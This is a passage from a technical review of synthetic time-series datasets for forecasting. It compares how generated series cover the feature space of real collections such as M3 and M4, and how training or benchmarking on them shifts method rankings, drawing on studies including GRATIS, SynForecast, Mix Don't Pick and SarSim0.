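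Absence from one collection is weak evidence that a kind of series doesn't exist. The generated yearly series occupy 548 grid cells where M3 has no series, so a researcher with only M3 might have dismissed most of the generated set as unrealistic. But M4 misses only 48 of the generated set's cells, so real series exist in about 500 of the cells that were empty in M3. Quarterly and monthly data show the same pattern, although all these counts are approximate because the grid changes with each pair of sets. M4's better coverage also comes partly from its larger size, and the generated series took their lengths from M4.

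Several kinds of evidence can help to decide about a particular region:

- **The size of the real collection.** If none of *n* randomly collected series lies in a region, its true share is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. For the 23,000 yearly M4 series, that is 0.013%. For the 359 weekly ones, it is 0.8%, so gaps in weekly data mean much less. The limit applies only to the kinds of series that the collectors were willing to include.
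- **Transformed real series.** A researcher can add up real series or measure them less often, as when daily product sales become weekly store sales. If the results land in the region, series of that kind already occur in practice.
- **A known mechanism.** A region is more plausible if a process from biology, engineering or economics can produce the series there. It is less plausible if the series break a rule of their supposed field, such as a warehouse shipping goods it doesn't have.
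- **The distance to the nearest real series.** A gap between two groups of real series is more likely to fill up than a region far from all of them.

None of these can prove that a kind of series will never occur.

Some researchers would include generated series that don't resemble real data in a benchmark, to find where a method fails before a user does. Muñoz and Smith-Miles defended their evolved test functions similarly. *Mix, Don't Pick* offers some support from model training, where it distinguishes how closely series resemble real data from how useful they are. But a series that helps train a model isn't necessarily a fair test of it.

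The argument against including series that nobody forecasts is that scores on them can mislead people who choose methods by average accuracy. A small group of series can decide which method has the best average, as in the invented example of regions A and B, and here that group may not occur in practice. Developers would also have a reason to tune their methods to those series.

The objection is a convincing reason to keep such series out of the main average, but a much weaker reason not to test on them at all. A benchmark can score them separately and publish each one's distance to the nearest real series. If someone later collects real series in that region of the feature space, the earlier results become useful immediately.

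## Whether wider coverage changes forecasting results

A wider test collection is useful to a forecaster only if it changes which method they would choose. Hyndman and colleagues tested this directly in 2016 by running the same methods on M3 and on series evolved to fill its gaps. Later evidence is less direct because it comes from researchers who used generated series to train either a program that picks a forecasting method or the forecasting model itself.

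### Rankings on M3 and on evolved series

Hyndman and colleagues ran six methods: naive, seasonal naive, ETS, ARIMA, STL-AR and Theta. ETS is an automatic form of exponential smoothing, and ARIMA combines differencing with weighted sums of past values and past noise. STL-AR removes the seasonal pattern with STL, forecasts the rest with an autoregressive model and adds the seasonal pattern back. Theta amounts to simple exponential smoothing plus half the slope of a straight line fitted to the series. The table gives the average MASE on yearly data, where the two naive forecasts are identical.

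| Yearly series | M3 | Evolved |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 3.17 | 1.93 |
| Theta | 2.77 | 2.09 |
| ETS | 2.86 | 2.67 |
| STL-AR | 2.95 | 2.44 |
| ARIMA | 2.96 | 2.46 |

All the other methods beat the naive forecast on M3, but none did on the evolved series. Theta was 0.40 ahead of the naive forecast on M3 and 0.16 behind it on the evolved series.

The likely reason is that M3 contains many yearly series with strong trends, which Theta extends and the naive forecast ignores. On a series without a trend, Theta still adds half of any slope the noise produces. On a perfectly straight line, the naive forecast misses by one year's growth after one year and by six years' growth after six, so its MASE over six years is 3.5. On a random walk, its typical error grows with the square root of the horizon, and its MASE is about 1.8. Its MASE is 3.17 on M3, close to the straight-line value, and 1.93 on the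 evolved series, close to the random-walk value.

The reversal depends on the target points, which Hyndman and colleagues spread over the map, giving trendless series a larger share than they have in M3. In a mixture of the two sets, Theta would keep its lead until the evolved series made up more than 71% of the total. The evolution method may also have contributed, since it doesn't tie the last values of a series to the earlier ones, and repeating the last observed value is a safe forecast when the future has little connection to the past. The published averages aren't enough to separate these two causes.

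Quarterly and monthly data show a different kind of change:

| | Quarterly, M3 | Quarterly, evolved | Monthly, M3 | Monthly, evolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.46 | 3.10 | 1.17 | 2.35 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.43 | 1.40 | 1.15 | 1.21 |
| STL-AR | 1.91 | 1.35 | 1.27 | 1.08 |
| ARIMA | 1.19 | 1.13 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| ETS | 1.18 | 1.07 | 0.86 | 0.93 |

ETS and ARIMA have similar accuracy and are much more accurate than both naive forecasts on both sets, so the wider collection would not change the choice of ETS or ARIMA over a naive forecast. But the two naive forecasts are almost equally accurate on M3, while on the evolved series the one that ignores the season has roughly twice the error of the seasonal one. STL-AR, which depends on a clear seasonal pattern, is worse than both naive forecasts on M3 and better than both on the evolved series. M3 alone would make STL-AR look like a poor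 method, although it is a reasonable one for strongly seasonal data. Theta scored 3.02 and 2.17 on the evolved quarterly and monthly series, close to the non-seasonal naive forecast, so the version tested probably made no adjustment for the season.

Averaged over all frequencies, ARIMA clearly beats seasonal naive on M3 (1.46 against 1.76) but ties with it on the evolved series (1.51 each). They tie because the evolved average weights the three frequencies equally, and seasonal naive does best on yearly data. With M3's proportions of yearly, quarterly and monthly series, ARIMA would lead on the evolved set (1.34 against 1.42).

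These results support Hyndman and colleagues' conclusion that findings from M3 need not hold for other collections. The results don't show which ranking is closer to what a company would find on its own data.

### A method selector trained on generated series

If the best method depends on a series' features, a program can learn the connection and use it to choose a method for each new series. Kang and colleagues trained such a selector entirely on GRATIS series and then applied it to M3:

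1. They generated 10,000 yearly, quarterly and monthly series and held back the last 6, 8 or 18 values of each.
2. They computed the features of the remaining part.
3. They ran nine standard forecasting methods on every series and recorded each method's MASE.
4. They fitted regressions that predict each method's MASE from the features.
5. For each M3 series, they computed the features, predicted the nine MASE values and used the method with the lowest one.

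In a second version, they averaged the nine forecasts and gave more weight to methods with a low predicted error. The weight of method *m* is

$$\vartheta_m=\frac{\exp\left(1/\widehat{\text{MASE}}_m^{\,3}\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left(1/\widehat{\text{MASE}}_j^{\,3}\right)}$$

For three methods with predicted values of 0.8, 0.9 and 1.2, the weights would be about 0.55, 0.31 and 0.14. The cube makes the weights highly sensitive to differences among accurate methods.

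The table shows the median MASE on M3. TBATS is an exponential smoothing method for complicated seasonal patterns.

| | Yearly | Quarterly | Monthly | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 1.898 | 0.841 | 0.710 | 0.855 |
| TBATS | 1.900 | 0.914 | 0.699 | 0.869 |
| ETS | 1.907 | 0.855 | 0.712 | 0.869 |
| Theta | 1.985 | 0.831 | 0.721 | 0.869 |
| Plain average of all nine methods | 1.964 | 0.834 | 0.736 | 0.872 |
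| Selected method | 1.713 | 0.792 | 0.694 | 0.831 |
| Weighted average | 1.759 | 0.784 | 0.688 | 0.807 |

Compared with ARIMA, the best single method, selection lowered the overall median by 3% and weighted averaging by 6%. The plain and weighted averages combine the same nine forecasts, so the 7% difference between them comes entirely from the weights, which the regressions learned from generated series.

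Any synthetic benchmark assumes that a method which does well on generated series with certain features also does well on real series with those features. Weights learned on GRATIS series did better than equal weights on M3, which is good evidence for this assumption. The size of the gain is less certain. Kang and colleagues used one kind of regression for yearly data and another for quarterly and monthly data, choosing whichever worked best for each. They don't state which series they used to judge this, and if they used M3, part of the gain comes from that choice. The median error can also fall even if the selector makes a few very bad choices, although their plots suggest that it avoided the largest errors.

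The experiment doesn't show that the gain came from wide coverage. To test that, Kang and colleagues would have needed to train a second selector on a narrower generated set, such as one restricted to the region where M3 lies, and compare the two.

An earlier selector relied on such a narrow set. *A classification framework for forecast-model selection* (Talagala, Hyndman and Athanasopoulos, 2018) started from real series and added simulated ones. According to GRATIS, the simulated series came from exponential smoothing and ARIMA models and were meant to resemble the real ones. The first experiment trained on M1 and tested on M3, and the second swapped the two. The numbers work out to 2,000 simulated series for each real yearly or quarterly series and 200 for each monthly one, so M1's 181 yearly series grew to more than 362,000. The simulation greatly increases the number of series but should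 add few new kinds. The two selectors also use different learning methods and choose from different lists of forecasting methods, so comparing their accuracy would not isolate the effect of coverage.

To find out whether more diverse training series improve accuracy, Talagala and colleagues trained the FFORMPP selector on real series from M1 and M3 and 10,000 simulated GRATIS series per frequency, then tested it on M4. They reported results comparable to those of other selection and combination methods, with less computation. They say the simulated series can be left out when the real sample is large and varied enough. For weekly, daily and hourly data they had no real training series, and they warn that training on simulated series alone could be dangerous if these don't represent the series to be forecast.

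Coverage has a more specific purpose in training a selector than in a benchmark. A regression is reliable only near the data it was fitted to, so a selector needs training series close to each series it will receive. Talagala and colleagues recommend training a new selector if many of the new series fall outside the region of the old training set. Training series far from any future real series don't help, and they can distort the fit.

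### Generators that favor their own kind of forecaster

Forecasting methods built on autoregressive rules may have an advantage on series generated from the same rules. GRATIS may favour such methods, because a fifth of its series come from a single autoregressive rule and nearly all contain a wandering component that differencing removes. ARIMA can represent such series almost exactly.

The selector's choices on M3 are consistent with a bias of this kind. It chose ARIMA for 45% of the series, random walk with drift for 19% and the naive forecast for 7%. All three belong to the ARIMA family. The next table compares how often the selector chose each method with that method's accuracy over all M3 series of the same frequency.

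| | Quarterly, chosen for | Quarterly, median MASE | Monthly, chosen for | Monthly, median MASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 41.3% | 0.841 | 55.6% | 0.710 |
| Random walk with drift | 29.1% | 0.988 | 13.9% | 0.894 |
| ETS | 7.1% | 0.855 | 4.3% | 0.712 |
| Theta | 5.4% | 0.831 | 2.0% | 0.721 |
| TBATS | 5.3% | 0.914 | 9.0% | 0.699 |

Theta had the lowest median error on quarterly data, but the selector chose it for only one series in 19. This doesn't prove that the selector is biased, since a method with a poor median can still be the best for 29% of the series. Testing for bias would require comparing how often each method had the lowest error on M3 with how often the selector chose it.

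Kang and colleagues reply that ARIMA is not always the best method on their generated series, which they attribute to the mixtures and random settings. They add that the MAR models they fitted to the yearly M3 series forecast worse than the naive method, even though the selector trained on MAR series did well.

The second reply doesn't answer the objection. The nine candidate methods don't include a MAR forecaster, so its accuracy on M3 doesn't show whether ARIMA gains from MAR-generated series. The poor result may also come from estimation, because some yearly M3 series have only 14 training values and a mixture of several rules has many parameters to estimate. The AR(10) model did badly on series of 18 values for the same reason. The better defense is that the selector beat ARIMA on M3. If the generated series had made ARIMA look far better than it is, the selector would have chosen it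 too often and lost to the other methods.

The bias would matter more in a benchmark than in a selector, because a benchmark's results are the scores on the generated series. A designer can limit the bias by using several unrelated generators and by checking whether a method keeps its rank when the series generated from its own family are left out.

### Missing daily cycles in SynForecast

Sprangers and colleagues trained two forecasting models, NHITS (with under 200,000 adjustable weights) and LightGBM, on their generated series and applied them to M4 without further training. For comparison, they trained the same models directly on the M4 series. They repeated everything 30 times with different samples.

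The benefit of training on synthetic data depended on how much history each series had. For daily, monthly and quarterly series with the shortest histories, the NHITS model trained on synthetic data had an error 26 to 34% lower than the one trained on M4. With the full history, its error was 7 to 17% higher at the four frequencies other than hourly. AutoETS or seasonal naive was the most accurate in nine of ten combinations of frequency and history length, so the experiment compares two ways of training small models but isn't a reason to use either.

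Hourly data were the exception. Training on synthetic series raised the error at every length. The error was 51% higher than the comparison model's with 96 observations and 4.6 times as high with the full history. The median strength of the 24-hour cycle was 0.03 in the generated series and 0.92 in the M4 series. Sprangers and colleagues then added a daily profile to most of the generated series and a weekly profile to many, leaving everything else about the series unchanged. This raised the median to 0.60, and the errors fell by 43 to 63% for both models.

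The same follow-up tested another explanation. The main experiment rescaled each series by the mean and standard deviation of its whole history, though the model received only the last 48 hours. A second version of NHITS rescaled each 48-hour input separately. The table gives the errors divided by those of seasonal naive, so a value of 1 means equal accuracy.

| | 96 observations | Full history |
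|---|---|---|
| NHITS, rescaled by series | 2.34 | 5.38 |
| NHITS, rescaled by series, cycles added | 1.34 | 2.01 |
| NHITS, rescaled by input | 2.17 | 1.91 |
| NHITS, rescaled by input, cycles added | 1.51 | 1.39 |
| LightGBM, rescaled by series | 3.17 | 6.37 |
| LightGBM, rescaled by series, cycles added | 1.49 | 2.49 |

With the full history, better rescaling reduced the error of NHITS about as much as adding cycles did, without changing the generated series. When each input was rescaled separately, adding cycles cut the error by only 27 to 30%. The missing cycles clearly mattered, but the 43 to 63% reduction in the first setup was partly due to how that setup prepared its inputs. Seasonal naive was still more accurate in every version.

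Hourly was also the frequency that the generated set covered worst, which fits the idea that coverage predicts usefulness. The other four frequencies offer a little more support. From the smallest coverage gap to the largest, they are daily, weekly, quarterly and monthly, and the NHITS trained on synthetic data kept its advantage until the history was 22.6, 16.9, 10.5 and 9.5 times as long as the forecast horizon, respectively. But four frequencies would fall in the same order by chance one time in 24. The two orders also stop matching if history is measured in observations or seasonal cycles, the other two scales Sprangers and colleagues used. The hourly set with cycles could have been a further test, but it has no coverage figure.

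### Leaving out one family of generators at a time

Sprangers and colleagues also removed one family of generators at a time, kept the total number of series roughly constant, and retrained the models. If coverage determined usefulness, removing an unusual kind of series should usually raise the error.

| Family removed | Effect on error, outside hourly data |
|---|---|
| Classical (SARIMA, exponential smoothing, whole-number autoregression) | about 2% higher |
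| Gaussian processes | about 1% higher |
| Heavy tails and switching regimes | about 1% higher |
| Long memory, chaotic, bounded and cyclic processes | about 1% lower |
| Simulated domains, procedural generators or mixture autoregressive | no effect that held for both models |

Removing long-memory and chaotic series, which few other generators in the set resemble, improved the forecasts slightly. The effects were small, and only the one for the classical family held for both models in the ten repetitions the researchers had planned. The other three appeared when they used 20. The mixture autoregressive series, the kind that GRATIS generates, had no clear effect because the set contained few of them and none were seasonal.

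Larger models may be more sensitive to the removal of a generator. Sprangers and colleagues cite *TempoPFN*, whose model has about 40 million weights. Removing a single generator raised its error by 2 to 14% in most cases, and removing the generator of continuous-time random processes raised it by 26%. Neither study measured how well the reduced sets covered the feature space, so a rise in error may come from a gap in coverage or from the loss of a pattern that the features don't describe.

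### Eleven generators and their mixture

The largest differences between generators appear in *Mix, Don't Pick*, which trained two forecasting models, Chronos-T5-Mini and Moirai-Small, from scratch on each of eleven generators. Each training set had a million series of 1,024 values. The models then forecast the 97 GIFT-Eval tasks without further training. The main score was the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which measures the error of a whole forecast distribution, divided by the CRPS of the seasonal naive forecast. The table shows results for the real training set, the mixture of all eleven generators, and six of the single generators.

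| Training series | Moirai-Small | Chronos-T5-Mini |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSynth (Gaussian processes) | 0.734 | 0.936 |
| Exponential smoothing | 0.820 | 1.976 |
| Sawtooth, square and triangle waves | 0.870 | 1.328 |
| Switching regimes in continuous time | 0.910 | 0.981 |
| ARIMA | 0.988 | 1.128 |
| Chaotic systems | 1.154 | 1.842 |
| Equal mixture of all eleven | 0.735 | 0.906 |
| Real series | 0.814 | 0.791 |

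The worst generator's error was 1.6 times the best one's for Moirai and 2.1 times for Chronos. The two models also ranked the generators differently, with a rank correlation of only about 0.23. Exponential smoothing series were the second-best training set for Moirai and the worst for Chronos. A generated set has the same coverage whichever model is trained on it, so coverage alone can't explain this difference.

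The mixture's results are some evidence that variety helps. For Chronos, its MASE was about 10% lower than KernelSynth's. Its CRPS was also lower, but that difference was within the range of chance. For Moirai, the mixture only matched the best single generator, KernelSynth, which is much less varied. Each single-generator result also comes from one training run.

Mixing generated and real series tests more directly whether generated series help by filling gaps, because the real training set was unbalanced. Hourly energy data made up 56% of it, since the researchers could use only series with at least 1,024 values. If generated series do help in this way, the gain should be largest in domains with few real series. The next table shows how the CRPS at short horizons changed when generated series replaced half of the real ones.

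| Domain | Share of the real training set | Moirai-Small | Chronos-T5-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 57.6% | −16% | −11% |
| Transport | 17.9% | −6% | +5% |
| Nature and climate | 15.9% | −7% | −5% |
| Web and cloud computing | 6.5% | −24% | +3% |
| Economics and finance | 1.0% | −18% | +2% |
| Sales | 1.0% | −2% | +2% |
| Health | 0.1% | −29% | −28% |

Health had the fewest real series and gained the most with both models. Otherwise, the link between having few real series and gaining more is weak. Sales had as few real series as economics and hardly changed, and energy gained a lot even though it already had more than half of the data. A domain's share of the training set is only a rough guide to which features are missing, since series from different domains can have the same features.

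*Mix, Don't Pick* also projected each generator's series onto a map fitted to the real training set, and found that different generators occupy different regions. It used these maps only as illustrations and left relating them to forecasting accuracy for future work. Since there is an error for each of the eleven generators, someone could calculate the share of real series that each generator fails to cover and test whether that share predicts its error.

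### When extra kinds of series do harm

The researchers above wanted a model that works on many kinds of data. In *Does Synthetic Data Help?*, Cazaux, Ásgeirsson and Stefánsson (2026) instead trained each model for one real dataset and added synthetic series to its training data. They made 4,218 runs with five neural networks on seven datasets, mainly of electricity, weather and traffic. When they kept all the real training data, adding synthetic series raised the error in 67% of trials.

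The effect of the synthetic data depended mostly on the forecasting network. With as many generated samples as real ones, the average error fell by 2.3% for TimesNet and 1.6% for iTransformer, but rose by 6.2% for SegRNN, 8.1% for PatchTST and 19.2% for DLinear. TimesNet and iTransformer can combine information from several variables, such as temperature and humidity, and Cazaux and colleagues think this is why they benefit from varied synthetic data.

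They also added one kind of series at a time. Averaged over all the networks, every kind made the forecasts worse:

| Kind of series added | Average increase in error |
|---|---|
| Season and trend | 10.5% |
| Long memory | 12.5% |
| Bursts of volatility | 16.7% |
| Switching regimes | 17.0% |

Cazaux and colleagues attribute the ranking to the test data, which mostly have smooth trends and regular seasons. A network that also learns to handle sudden regime changes uses some of its capacity on patterns that won't appear in testing. They think the ranking could reverse on financial data. In their summary they describe the season-and-trend series as reliably helpful, but these series increased error by 10.5% on average, so they were only less harmful than the others.

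In this setting, training on series from outside the target's region of the feature space uses up model capacity. Such series can still be included in a benchmark if they are used only for testing, because testing doesn't use up capacity. But a global model learns from all the benchmark's series at once, so adding unusual series could lower its accuracy on the ordinary ones and change its rank, even if the benchmark scores the unusual series separately.

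Adding generated series can improve forecasts when real data is scarce. Trained on only 10% of the weather data plus generated series, TimesNet had an error of 0.2841, slightly below the 0.2850 it reached with all the real data. But across 16 combinations of dataset and amount of data, adding generated series beat training on the reduced real data alone in only four cases for TimesNet and three for iTransformer.

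### Training on simulation alone

The strongest case for synthetic training data is *Zero-shot Forecasting by Simulation Alone*, whose simulator, SarSim0, generated about a billion different series during training. The networks received no real data before the tests. The table gives the MASE on two real benchmarks, GIFT-Eval and the M-Series, which consists of M1, M3, M4 and a tourism collection. The GIFT-Eval values are relative to seasonal naive, so they can't be compared with the M-Series values.

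| Model and training data | GIFT-Eval | M-Series |
|---|---|---|
| PatchTST, SarSim0 | 0.837 | 0.877 |
| PatchTST, KernelSynth | 0.977 | 1.051 |
| PatchTST, ForecastPFN's generator | 1.346 | 0.949 |
| PatchTST, each benchmark's own training data | 0.848 | 1.613 |
| Chronos-Base, mostly real data | 0.870 | 0.878 |
| AutoARIMA, fitted to each series | 1.074 | 0.843 |

Synthetic data harmed PatchTST, among other networks, in the study by Cazaux and colleagues. In this study, PatchTST did better when trained on simulated series alone than on each benchmark's real training data. The type of network therefore can't be the only thing that decides whether synthetic data help. The two studies also differ in the number of series, the length of training and the range of the test data.

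SarSim0's lead over KernelSynth is not purely a result of better series, because KernelSynth is so slow that the researchers could generate only 10 million series with it, about a hundredth of SarSim0's number. When PatchTST was trained on KernelSynth's series instead of ForecastPFN's, it was much more accurate on GIFT-Eval but less accurate on the M-Series. AutoARIMA was the most accurate model in the table on the M-Series and the second worst on GIFT-Eval. Both benchmarks consist of real data, so the kind of real series they contain can reverse a ranking as thoroughly as evolved series did.

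Removing parts of the simulator also helped on one benchmark and hurt on another. After 250,000 training steps, removing the random bursts and spikes raised PatchTST's error on GIFT-Eval from 0.838 to 0.859, but lowered it on the M-Series from 0.922 to 0.861. The bursts help with noisy data but hurt on short, regular business series. With twice as much training, the error with the full simulator fell to 0.877 on the M-Series, so longer training can partly make up for irrelevant variety.

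The researchers also searched for real series that their simulator can't produce, using an outlier detector to find the windows of monthly M4 data least like any simulated window. Most of these contained a sudden shift in level or trend, or a one-time spike or outage. This is more useful to a simulator designer than a coverage percentage because it shows what to add. The researchers suggest adding switching regimes and changing volatility, but have not tested whether that improves forecasts.

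A model can also forecast well in parts of the feature space that its training data doesn't cover. Although the simulator's core is linear, the same networks forecast four physical systems, including a pendulum and the chaotic Lorenz equations, about as accurately as models pretrained on real data.

### From training data to test data

The hourly results from SynForecast show most clearly how a gap in training data could damage a benchmark. Real hourly series have strong daily cycles, and seasonal naive, which repeats the previous day's values, was the most accurate method that Sprangers and colleagues tried on M4. If hourly values were independent noise around a constant level, seasonal naive would have an average error 41% higher than forecasting the mean, because its forecasts would contain noise as well as the outcomes. The first hourly set that Sprangers and colleagues made had almost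 no daily cycle, so a benchmark made from it would probably have ranked seasonal naive near the bottom.

Success in training is a much weaker guide for designing benchmarks. A training set works if a model can learn from it, but a test set must also separate good methods from bad ones. Perfectly regular waves can teach a network about seasonality, but they would be useless for ranking methods because nearly every competent one would forecast them without error. *Mix, Don't Pick* also found that the generators that were good for training differed between its two models, and a benchmark can't be designed to suit just one model.

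A direct test would run the same methods on real and generated series from the same regions of the map and check whether the same method wins on both in each region. Suppose two methods differ by 0.05 in MASE within a region, and the difference varies between series with a standard deviation of 0.5. With 400 series, the standard error is 0.025, just small enough to detect the difference. The yearly M4 series occupy about 605 grid cells, with an average of 38 series in each, so each region would have to combine about ten cells. If the same method won on both real and generated series in most regions, it would be more reasonable to trust the generated ones where no real series exist.
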